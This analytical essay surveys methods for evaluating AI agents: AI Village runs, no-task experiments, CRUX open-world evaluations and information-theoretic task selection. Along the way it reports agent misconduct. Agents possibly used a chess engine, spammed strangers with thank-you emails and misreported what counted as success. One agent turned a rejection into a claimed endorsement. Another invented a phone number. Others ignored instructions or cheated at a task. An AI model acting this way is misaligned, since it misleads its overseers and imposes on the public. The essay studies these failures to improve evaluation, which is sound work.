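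The tournament was worthless as a measure of chess skill, but it is less clear whether the agents cheated. According to the machine-written account in AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament*, the agents found that the website Lichess forbids computer-assisted players. A member of staff told them this was fine as long as they played only each other. The staff presumably meant that AI agents could use the site, but an agent could have taken the answer as permission to use an engine. A brief that said "choose every move yourself" would have removed the ambiguity and shown the staff whether agents obey such a rule. Without that instruction, the staff learned instead that some agents will use a tool when asked to win at chess.

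The agents put most of their effort into operating the website. They clicked the wrong squares, blamed the site and eventually switched to sending their moves by program. Three of the ten finished no games, according to the results the staff posted the following Monday. Those results also cast doubt on one of Tekofsky's comparisons. To show that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly double the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Tekofsky cites 15 chess matches for Opus and 8 for Sonnet. According to the staff's list, Opus lost all three games it finished and Sonnet finished none, so Tekofsky's numbers must mostly count games that the agents started but didn't finish.

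The machine-written account calls DeepSeek's chess bot "a real achievement in agent capabilities". It never mentions Stockfish.

### Hundreds of thank-you emails

For Christmas week, the staff asked the agents for "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can". The kickoff message, in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), was more exact than the poverty brief. It gave the agents a deadline and something to count, and an act counted only if the agent had confirmation that the person appreciated it. It also recommended that the ten agents pursue many directions in parallel.

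A thank-you email fits this brief, takes a minute to write and can go to anyone with a public address. The agents also answered viewers' requests and gave technical support, but according to the timeline they mainly emailed programmers, teachers and researchers. The staff had asked for proof that people were pleased, but the agents kept spreadsheets and followed a procedure for proving that each message had left the outbox. By Christmas Day, Claude Haiku 4.5 had counted 157 acts, and the group had received one clearly positive reply.

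Some recipients were angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied only "Stop". The programmer Rob Pike responded furiously in public, and Simon Willison traced the email Pike had received to the Village's goal for the week. According to Gizmodo, Binksmith, who co-created the Village, acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the project as a way to observe the agents' tendencies.

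The kindness week is a more convincing observation than the chess week because the agents ignored a condition that the staff had stated. But the staff had also asked for "as many" acts as possible, which rewards volume. They had published their analysis of the earlier emails a month before, yet the new kickoff message still set no limit on writing to strangers. The people who received the emails had not agreed to take part in an experiment, a problem that a benchmark on a closed machine doesn't have.

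On 26 December the staff told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. They later added a tool that agents must use to request approval before contacting a person, and they approve only messages that would be of substantial value to the recipient. These rules protect the public, but they also prevent the Village from continuing to show what its agents would send if nobody checked.

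### After the obvious steps

Late-2025 agents stayed on task much longer than earlier ones, but Tekofsky observes that they often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks. Tekofsky does not measure this decline, though other runs fit the description.

In June 2026 the staff set a goal worded almost the same as the poverty brief. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that the strongest agents put a website of first-aid guides online within 11 minutes. They spent the rest of the week adding topics, a print version, offline access and a dark mode. When the staff asked them to check every hour whether their approach was working, they all reported that they were reaching almost nobody. They had no good way to change that, partly because they now needed permission to contact people.

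The June agents seem to have been more careful than the October ones. When one proposed publishing translations to reach 2.4 billion more people, another noticed that each "translation" was the English text with a language label in front. Nobody had stopped the Heifer claim in October in the same way. But this is weak evidence of progress, because the staff had since changed both the models and the rules on outreach, and the account of the June week is machine-written.

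The drop-off also appears outside the Village. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Ou, 2026) describes a software project in which one agent set goals, a second wrote code, a third tested it and a fourth documented it. Over a week, the agents went from building substantial features to renaming variables, adjusting log formats and fixing conditions that could never occur. The agent in charge of strategy never proposed a change to the basic design.

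Kozobarich suggests that agents with an open-ended goal often have no score to track, so they invent their own signs of completion and often choose bad ones. This can make them stop too early or carry on too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes before the end of the day after repeatedly promising to make progress, and the staff eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents. Experimenters may therefore learn from the later days of a long run how agents fill time, but little about how they handle the harder part of the goal.

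### Letting agents choose

The staff have also given the agents time with no goal at all, beginning in 2025 with short "holidays" between goals. During one holiday in August, the agents could ask people to do things in the physical world. Kozobarich describes how a proposal for a work of art visible from space became a scavenger hunt and then, within five minutes, a worldwide scheme with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense given the one before. According to the machine-written history in AI Digest's list of goals, the agents then lost two days because they couldn't share a working link to an online form.

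Later that month the agents had a full week to pursue whatever they liked, and spent most of it documenting supposed software bugs. The staff responded by adding conditions to later invitations:

| Week of | What the staff added | Some of what the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025 | No documents or spreadsheets, and no reports of supposed bugs | Generative art, a bot for NASA's astronomy pictures, a news digest, an archive of AI papers |
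| 8 December 2025 | Something entirely new, with inbox zero as a side-quest | A dashboard of Village activity, letters to people about AI consciousness, a catalogue of "friction" in the computers |
| 16 February 2026 | Keep acting, and do not "sleep, wait, or monitor" | An archive of the Village, a handbook for it, essays about working with other agents |

In the October kickoff message, included in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), the staff explain that the bugs "are not real" and come from the agents' own mistakes. They had to repeat this in December, when two Gemini agents built the catalogue of friction.

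The February message is in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026). According to the machine-written account, the handbook grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in a day, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a series of 52 essays on subjects such as coordination and forgetting. The agents also compiled a timeline of 487 events in the Village's history. Nearly all the large projects were about the Village itself. After the staff stopped the agents from waiting, many agents turned to work that never runs out and that nobody outside the Village can reject.

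Two other weeks left the choice to the agents in a more structured way. In January 2026 they elected a leader, DeepSeek-V3.2, to set the goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* reports that the group built a text game and then started on a knowledge base. In February each agent set the others a challenge that it expected to win. AI Digest's *Challenge each other* covers the first three. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly judged that a race would suit a small, fast model and won by three seconds, but GPT-5.2 won the contests that two Claude Opus models had designed to suit themselves. This format is more useful than a free week in one respect, because each agent's choice comes with a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

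### Experiments with no task

The Village's agents start a free week with months of notes and a chat with many other agents. Three smaller projects studied what an agent does without either.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models three times each, with instructions that included "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The agent could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. It could not run code or act on the outside world.

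Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In some, the agent set itself a project. In one o3 run, the agent began with ant colonies, devised a search algorithm that uses "negative pheromones" to mark bad routes, wrote a program to test it and found four bugs by reading the code. In others, the agent ran experiments on itself. In one Gemini run, the agent wrongly predicted its own first action in the next cycle. In the rest, the agent philosophised about its own nature.

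| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The split between models is striking, but each model was run only three times. Szeider also used settings that keep a model's output close to its most likely answer, which makes repeated runs more alike. Those settings can't fully explain the split, because Grok 4 had one of the lowest and still produced all three patterns.

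The instructions were not neutral either, since they described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and explained its cycles and memory. An agent that can only write notes and talk to an operator has few subjects more readily available than itself. The operator also told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which had to propose a task before solving it. It could read and write files, and kept notes in a file between runs. Left alone, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for special kinds of number. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data.

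Small changes to the setup made a large difference. The agent didn't explore its files unless the instructions encouraged it to, and when they did, it often got stuck rereading the same ones. If it forgot to record a finished task, it proposed the same one in the next run. It chose the most varied tasks when the instructions had it store each task with its action and outcome. It was reliable with detailed instructions but failed on deliberately vague ones, sometimes because it gave up too early. These are qualitative observations of a weak model, and stronger models may not fail in the same ways.

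Ou's experiment was the least formal. After the pipeline began producing trivial changes, Ou removed its roles one by one until a single agent remained, with a clean computer and an instruction to decide for itself what to do. Each run went through 42 rounds, and Ou restarted from scratch several times, without reporting exactly how many. Anthropic's Claude built Conway's Game of Life every time, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules and form complicated patterns. OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app every time. The programming language sometimes changed between runs. Both projects ended in code too tangled to maintain.

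Ou then gave Claude one guideline, to spend about 80% of its effort consolidating existing work and 20% exploring. The guideline contained no goal, but it changed the kind of work Claude did. Without it, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulator, whereas with it Claude moved on to more advanced mathematical versions of the same idea.

### A disposition or only a default

Ou sees a "default orientation" in these choices and warns against reading much more into them. A computer with a terminal strongly encourages a model to write code, and Ou did not try other environments or compare model versions. A default is what a model produces when nothing in front of it favours one choice over another. A disposition should also appear in different settings and persist when the brief favours a different choice.

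Five of Szeider's models were also in the Village during the free week of October 2025, and the timeline describes what all of them except Grok 4 did. GPT-5 and o3 behaved much as they had for Szeider, setting themselves projects (the archive of AI papers and the NASA bot). Opus 4.1, which had philosophised in all three of Szeider's runs, instead surveyed online learning platforms and built a timeline of AI history. Gemini 2.5 Pro had studied itself for Szeider but worked on news in the Village. This suggests that the introspection of Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be a default for an agent that has only a notebook, though the evidence from the Village is a machine-written account of a single week.

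However, in one of Szeider's runs, Opus also turned to the Game of Life, as an example of how simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. This is a small hint that Ou's result wasn't due only to the presence of a terminal.

Habits that persisted after correction are better evidence of dispositions. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5 and o3 neglected assigned goals for weeks at a time to work on spreadsheets. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still blaming its environment in June 2026, when it spent a week investigating "systemic attacks" and finished none of the games the staff had asked it to play. But it had also been carrying its own notes about broken software from goal to goal, which may have kept the habit going. Tekofsky raises this problem and asks whether a fresh copy of Gemini would develop the same habit.

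An experimenter could test how surroundings affect an agent's behavior by starting several copies with empty notes and giving them the same goal in different surroundings. The Village staff have tried something similar on a small scale. When agents competed to win as many games as possible, they copied each other's choice of game. In repeat runs without the shared information, each agent stayed with the first game it chose, so the copying depended on the group.

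An agent's behaviour without a task can be useful to know even if it is only a default. Szeider argues that agents in ordinary use also meet idle periods, unclear tasks and errors, and that this behaviour may help predict what they do in those situations. None of the three no-task experiments tested whether it does.

### Does easy output teach anything?

Critics can object that this freedom mostly produces work that is easy to finish and show. The agents wrote prime-number checkers, to-do apps, handbooks and essays about themselves. Hardly any of these projects could fail, so the agents were completing trivial work on a large scale. The public anecdotes are also selective. Binksmith acknowledges that the staff can highlight only a fraction of the agents' output, and they naturally choose what is surprising or funny. The staff have now released more than a year of transcripts, so other researchers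 can check how typical the stories are.

Supporters reply that the drift is itself the finding. The Village gave agents a vague aim and an email account, and one of them presented a rejection as an endorsement. A benchmark author would have had to imagine that behaviour before writing a test for it. Now that it is known, it would be easy to study under a precise brief. An experimenter could give many fresh agents the same rejection letter, ask each to write 20 appeals to imaginary charities, and count the false claims.

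This reply is persuasive when the agents had a real alternative and the brief did not push them towards what they did. It is persuasive for the invented endorsements, since truthful emails were just as easy to send and Gemini sent some. It is less so for the 52 essays, because the staff had told the agents to keep acting and not to wait. It is also less persuasive when a behaviour is repeated. The first time agents spent a free week documenting themselves, they showed something new, but another archive of that kind adds little unless the experimenter has changed something and predicted the effect.

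The reply also concerns only what an agent tends to do. An agent that spends a free week writing a history of its own group may be capable of much harder work, and the experimenter will not find out without asking for it.

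## The case for one concrete real-world task studied closely

An experimenter who distrusts automatic checks can test what an agent can do by giving it one concrete job in the real world. The brief names an end state, such as an app on sale in Apple's App Store. The agent has to reach that state on the live internet, where websites try to keep out bots and strangers decide whether the work is acceptable. People may help the agent past certain obstacles, and they record each time they do.

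Kapoor and colleagues call such experiments open-world evaluations. In April 2026 they started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run them regularly. The team has ties to both of the other approaches, since Tekofsky is a co-author and Carlini commented on the design of the first experiment. They want open-world evaluations to complement benchmarks, not replace them.

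### How benchmarks can mislead in both directions

To turn a job into a benchmark, an author has to specify it exactly and have a program check the result. Kapoor and colleagues argue that whatever is "precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimize for". A developer can use similar tasks and checks to train a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it each time it passes. Harbor, a leading platform for running agent benchmarks, also supports this kind of training. Keeping the test tasks secret helps only partly, because the model may have practised on similar ones. Scores can then rise faster than the ability to do jobs that nobody has turned into a test.

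Benchmarks also tend to leave out the awkward parts of real jobs, though some authors are trying to restore them. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks that agents receive as short requests in realistic workspaces full of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. On average, agents running on the leading models failed to complete four tasks in ten. A large benchmark can therefore include some of this mess, but a company whose staff may reject the agent's work is much harder to reproduce than a folder of receipts.

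Benchmarks can understate ability too. An agent that could do a task may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA, reaches a website's limit on requests or can't get a button to respond. Nobody can stand by to help when there are hundreds of tasks. Most benchmark developers also can't afford to spend $1,000 on each attempt, so agents work with smaller budgets than they would in a serious project. Kapoor and colleagues add that a benchmark needs many tasks only because it measures average performance. They want to know the best an agent can do with generous resources, because what is expensive and difficult today may soon be cheap and common, and institutions need time to prepare.

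The point about training is stronger as a criticism of benchmarks than as a defence of open-world tasks. Whether an app is on sale also has an exact answer, and a developer could in principle train a model on it. The main obstacle is that each attempt takes days and uses up reviewers' time at a real company.

### Five loose criteria

Kapoor and colleagues use five questions to decide whether something is an open-world evaluation:

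- Does it take place among live users, services or platforms?
- Would the task take a person days or weeks?
- Is there only one task, or a handful?
- Can people step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test?
- Does the verdict rest mainly on a close reading of the logs?

No single criterion decides whether a project counts as this kind of evaluation. Carlini's compiler project counts, although his agents worked in a sealed environment, because it was one long task with human involvement and a qualitative assessment. The same task can also count or not depending on how it is graded. OpenAI designed GDPval, a collection of long professional tasks, for expert graders, but people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model. An impressive use of an agent counts only if someone systematically documents what the agent did and publishes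 the account.

These criteria don't require a specific objective. The AI Village is on the team's list of ten earlier examples, despite its broad goals. The list also shows how much a close look can change the meaning of a headline:

| Experiment | Headline | What a closer look found |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend: Claude runs a small office shop | Made a weekly profit in its second phase | Journalists still talked the agent into giving products away |
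| Cursor's browser: hundreds of agents work for a week | Over a million lines of code | It could display simple websites but was far from ready for use |
| vinext: an engineer and Claude rebuild a web framework | Covered 94% of the original's functions for about $1,100 | Security gaps, and heavy reliance on tests and tools that people had already written |
| "Can You Train a Computer?": agents train a model to work as a general-purpose computer | Claude Code succeeded | It succeeded only with human guidance, and both agents cheated when working alone |

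According to Kapoor and colleagues, almost every published example lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or a report of cost and ability together. They created CRUX partly to provide all four.

### Publishing a simple app

The App Store run was the first CRUX experiment. Other researchers had already studied programming at length, but not the bureaucracy that follows it. Apple requires digital certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public web address and several compliance forms. Its reviewers can then reject the app, and the developer has to work out what was wrong and resubmit. The team asked for a simple app, which put most of the difficulty into this process. If the agent had failed at a demanding app, it would have been harder to tell whether the programming or Apple's process caused the failure.

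The success criterion was publication. The team counted interventions and also checked on the agent once a day in case it had silently stalled. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold that the team left nearly unchanged. Preparing the computer, accounts and logging took about eight hours of human work and $50.

Two dry runs exposed faults in the scaffold, which the team fixed before the real attempt. The dry runs stopped before the agent submitted anything because the team didn't want to fill Apple's queue with tests. As a result, the team could not rehearse the stage they cared about most.

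In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. People had to step in five times over the whole experiment, but four of those interventions did not reflect a weakness of the agent. A person had to log in to the developer account and approve Apple's two-factor login prompts, because Apple blocks software from approving them. The team also restarted OpenClaw after a crash and gave the final permission to publish, which Apple's rules required.

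The fifth did. The agent lost track of login details the team had already given it and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing them. The agent then found a stored access key that let it continue without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues classify this as a failure of memory, not skill, because the agent recovered as soon as somebody prompted it.

This count leaves out the invented phone number because nobody intervened. The agent entered a number reserved for fiction, Apple accepted it, and the team noticed only when they reviewed the logs later. The essay version of the study does list it as a second error. Counting only interventions gives an agent that makes something up a better score than one that asks. An experimenter who counts requests for help should therefore also search the logs for times when the agent should have asked and didn't.

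The logs also show why the run cost what it did. The team had set the agent to check on Apple's review every 5 minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent began, without being told to, handing the checks to subagents (helper agents with less to read) and keeping shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the earlier rate, a ten-day wait would have cost about $8,400 instead of the roughly $975 the team paid.

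The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its App Store screenshots has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved it anyway, so publication is weak evidence of quality. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, which the app's simplicity may have made more likely. The team therefore never saw how the agent would handle a rejection, which was part of the difficulty they wanted to test. The run shows that an agent could get a simple app through an uneventful review. That was enough to make the team worry about spam, since a spammer would have to pay for the setup only once, and they warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

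### Giving an agent an unpublished research question

No outcome in research shows success as clearly as an app going on sale. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluations to test agents on research. An agent receives the central question of a research paper that is not yet public and writes its own paper, which the original authors review as they would a conference submission.

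They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about language models' "personas", their stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether personas can be "decomposed, measured, and controlled as positions in a structured" space of traits by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The brief explained why existing methods were unsatisfactory and asked for a way to shift behaviour through the weights, evidence on whether the shifts were independent and could be combined, and at least one test of a behaviour the agent had not trained the model to show.

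The other paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data. Such models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they received. The agent had to "design, theoretically justify, and empirically validate" an alarm that would go off when accuracy had fallen and stay silent when the data had changed harmlessly. The agent could look inside the model, but the alarm had to work without the right answers for the new data. The brief called the solution path "open", but the method had to depend on something special about this type of model.

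The rest of the set-up was the same for both questions. Claude Opus 4.8, again on OpenClaw, had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had five days, later extended to six, and full internet access. Its budget was $3,000 for its own running costs, plus further credit for experiments on rented processors. It could check its remaining time and money at any moment. It could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a subagent that saw only the draft and a NeurIPS review form.

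The team told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. The agents also had to seek AI reviews at set points and keep the paper and its abstract within length limits. They acknowledged the exploration rules early on and then ignored them. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the NeurIPS limit of nine, and would have been rejected without review. The team had also bought each agent one $60 review from the best of the outside tools, but one agent never used it.

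### What the agents did with six days

The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results and settled on it after five hours. A later comparison with a rival technique overturned its main claim. The other agent considered six approaches to the alarm and rejected them all within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such alarm could work, and then put it through ten rounds of review and revision. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

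The authors of the original papers rejected both results:

| | Personas | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and choices of method "bizarre". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the other paper, objected that it concluded from a few failed attempts that nothing of the kind could work.

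Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures in the logs. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires and tested ambitious ideas on data too small or artificial to support a conclusion. When reviews were bad, they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They never abandoned an approach and started again. They had little sense of how much they could do with the time and money left. They also followed their instructions less closely as the run went on.

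The agents' own AI review process never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But it listed the worst faults beside many minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as roughly equal. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty processors and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The team found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents were too ready to give up attractive claims. These strengths surprised the team, which had collected predictions from twelve co-authors before sharing any results. Nine had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%.

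To check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier agent's problems, the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The earlier agent had spent too little, but this one spent nearly all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with only a few hundred dollars going to writing the paper and the rest to trying out ideas. It used a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes, but it also ran experiments that were too small and ended with a negative result.

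The evidence comes from two questions and a few runs, so it can't show how often agents would fail at research in general. It does suggest that the type of task mattered, because the older Opus 4.6 had published an app with almost the same set-up. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan, offers similar evidence from a larger sample. It tested seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and found that the agents worked more like engineers optimising a system than independent researchers. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined known techniques.

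Both studies describe models from mid-2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. Even at the time, Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### An open question with a yardstick

A shadow evaluation leaves the agent free to choose its method and even its answer. The experimenter still has a standard to judge by, because conferences already have review forms and the reviewers have spent months on the same question. The unpublished paper serves much like the reference solution in a benchmark. It shows that people could make progress on the question, so an agent's failure doesn't prove that the task was impossible. Since the paper is not online, the agent can't copy it.

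The alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. Reviewers then can't be biased against AI, but they often know little about the exact subject, and a developer can submit many papers and report only the ones that were accepted. Decisions are also inconsistent for human papers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

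That inconsistency limits shadow evaluations too. If the agents had scored 3 or 4 out of 6, a different reviewer might easily have reached the opposite verdict, but that is much less likely with scores of 1 and 2.

Both reviewers in this study had co-authored the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had their own answer to the question, so they were not independent. In a side comment not meant for the review, Africa added that the agent's paper missed the point of the original. One of the aims Africa mentions, a space that researchers could search for new personas, was not in the brief, so the agent can hardly be blamed for missing it. But Africa's formal objections, such as hand-picked traits and a possibly circular way of measuring them, don't depend on that aim.

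The alarm brief also had a weakness. Kirgis and colleagues report that the original authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising paths, but the background section listed four special features of these models, with a warning that an alarm that ignored them would waste information. The agent tested signals from inside the model and found that they didn't help. In a review, Nguyen agrees that those particular signals don't work, but the agent wrongly concluded that no other signals from inside the model could.

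The brief required a paper and gave the agent no way to report that it had failed to find an answer. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the agent towards a negative-results paper. The brief could easily have included an option to report failure, which would have made the agent's choice easier to interpret.

### Rules for setting such a task

The two experiments suggest that anyone writing such a brief should first state what the run measures and what would follow from success. Collecting predictions beforehand also helps, because it shows which results were surprising and stops people from claiming afterwards that they expected them.

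The team should also set rules about human help before the run starts. It should tell the agent which obstacles it can hand over, and record when, why and how anyone steps in. Some cases will still require judgement. Kapoor and colleagues note that they chose to classify the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure fault rather than the agent's.

In the research experiment, the team intervened three times. They repaired a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. They extended the deadline when the agents submitted drafts that the agents' own reviewer had rejected, along with a list of what they would do with more time. Since the extra day and the rewrite could only help the agents, they don't weaken the finding that the papers failed. If the papers had passed, readers could reasonably have asked how much the help contributed.

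A record of interventions from a single run shows where the agent received help, but it can't fully show how the agent would have done alone. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) explains that each intervention changes everything that follows, including later opportunities to intervene. It proposes randomly deciding whether a person intervenes at a given point, so that researchers can compare what happens with and without help. This needs many runs, which makes it impractical for a task that costs thousands of dollars.

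Dry runs should come before the main attempt and test the brief as well as the software. An early trial of the research task showed that GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively, so the team switched to Opus 4.8. In two further trials, with the model's extended reasoning switched off, the agents explored too little and produced poor papers. The team added the exploration rule in response, but it didn't solve the problem. These trials used the same two questions as the final runs, so the team risked tailoring the instructions to them. To limit that risk, the team made only changes that would make sense for any machine-learning project.

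The report should give the full cost and break it down by stage. A reader told only that the app cost $1,000 would badly overestimate the price of building and submitting one.

Finally, the team should release the logs, so that outsiders can check the interpretation and look for what it missed. Sometimes the release has to wait. Kirgis and colleagues held back the detailed logs for one of their questions because the original paper was still unpublished. Even complete logs may be too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (2026) notes that long runs can produce billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It also warns that using a model to analyse the logs can make an evaluation harder to follow, because the model adds more text, may sound too confident and makes errors that are difficult to verify.

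### Objections and replies

This method needs experts, who are scarce. Reviewing one agent's paper properly can take days, which is why the shadow evaluation covered only two papers. Kapoor and colleagues reply that the effort adds depth, since experts notice cheating, partial successes and fragile workarounds that an automatic score would not show. But the shortage seems to slow the work. In April the team planned a new evaluation every one or two months, and only the two described here seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

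Critics can also say that success is less clear once people are allowed to help. The team accepts this and relies on documentation to show what the agent contributed. That worked for the app, where a reader can review how each of the five interventions was classified and disagree. It works less well for research, where much of the assessment is a matter of opinion. For example, the co-authors could not agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed to an idea too early.

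Experimenters also have a lot of freedom in choosing the task, designing the scaffold and reading the logs, and their expectations may influence all three. Members of the core CRUX team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and their study found that agents are poor at open-ended AI research. They disclose these doubts, and they also recruited co-authors with different expectations, gave the agents generous budgets and invited critics to collaborate on later studies. These steps make deliberate bias unlikely, but a more optimistic team might still have chosen questions on which the agents did better.

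The most serious limitation is that these experiments can't rank models. With one or two runs per model, two attempts by the same model may differ more than attempts by different models. Kapoor and colleagues concede this and recommend the method for finding out what an agent can do, not which agent is best. Comparisons over time are also difficult, because the internet keeps changing and may come to contain the answer. The personas paper is already public, so a new model could look it up. Kirgis and colleagues reply that there will always be new unpublished papers to use. But each new paper brings a new question, so next year's agent may score better only because its question was easier.

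## How hard the goal should be

Long runs are expensive, so an experimenter should prefer goals whose outcome is hard to predict. Information theory gives a way to measure this. The entropy of a result is the observer's uncertainty before seeing it, in units called bits. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a yes-or-no result has an entropy of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

When agents have an even chance of passing a task, the result carries 1 bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no result can carry. When they pass 95% of the time, it carries only 0.29 bits on average, and at 99% it carries 0.08. A task that agents fail 99% of the time is just as uninformative, because its result also carries 0.08 bits on average.

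Entropy is only an upper limit on how much evaluators can learn from a result. A fair coin toss also has 1 bit of entropy, but they would learn nothing about an agent from it. A good task also has to be one that stronger agents pass more often than weaker ones.

Test theory, the statistics behind school and university exams, combines the two requirements. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) applies its two-parameter model to agents. The probability P that an agent passes a task is

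P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale, so an agent whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The information that the task provides about θ is then

I = a²P(1 − P).

This quantity, which is not in bits, measures how precisely we can estimate the agent's ability from a result. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the agent has an even chance of passing, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. With equal discrimination, 25 tasks at even odds therefore give about as precise an estimate as 132 tasks that the agent passes 95% of the time. Because the discrimination, a, is squared, doubling it makes a task four times as informative.

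### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent can run a certain kind of project unaided. An easy demonstration would succeed 90% of the time if the agent has this ability and 80% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a success moves the experimenter's belief to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The table compares this demonstration with a harder task and with one that is nearly impossible.

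| | Easy demonstration | Harder task | Nearly impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the agent has the ability | 90% | 60% | 2% |
| Chance of success if it doesn't | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Belief after a success | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| Belief after a failure | 33% | 30% | 49% |
| Expected gain in bits | 0.014 | 0.28 | 0.010 |

The expected information gain is the entropy of the result minus the entropy that would remain if the experimenter already knew whether the agent had the ability. The result of the easy demonstration has an entropy of 0.61 bits, but about 0.60 bits of that is due to chance and would remain. The experimenter can expect to learn about 20 times as much from the harder task, even though the agent will probably fail it.

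A success on a nearly impossible task would show that the agent has the ability being tested, but success is so unlikely that the task yields few bits of information on average. Bits don't measure how much the answer matters, though. If the ability were dangerous, an experimenter might reasonably run the task anyway, which is why METR accepted tasks where only a success would be alarming.

### When the guessed rates are wrong

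The experimenter has to guess the success rates, and a bad guess can make the result badly wrong. If the harder task has a weak verifier, an agent without the ability might pass 40% of the time instead of 5%. After a success, the experimenter would then be only 60% confident that the agent has the ability, and the expected information gain would fall from 0.28 bits to 0.03. Fixing the verifier would improve this task more than making the goal harder.

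*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses a version of the model with two extra parameters that cover this kind of fault. One is a floor, the rate at which even a very weak agent passes by chance. The other is a ceiling on the pass rate, which is below 100% if something about the task or its set-up makes even a very strong agent fail.

Researchers who already have results from many agents can estimate pass rates instead of guessing them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) shortens benchmarks by keeping only the tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70%. P(1 − P) at either end of that range is still 84% of its maximum, so a task's pass rate doesn't have to be exactly 50%. But the method needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four.

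*SecProbe* (2026), a cybersecurity evaluation, creates new tasks at the levels of ability it has measured least well. Starting from 150 tasks, it needed 94 more to reach its target precision, compared with 178 when it added tasks at random.

*Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* warns that using the information formula alone tends to select tasks that are too hard and too similar, which makes the short test predict the full score less accurately. The paper's method sorts tasks by difficulty and takes the most informative ones from each level.

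Someone planning a single $20,000 run cannot use any of these methods. A reasonable substitute is to choose a goal that the previous model nearly reached, as Carlini did with the compiler.

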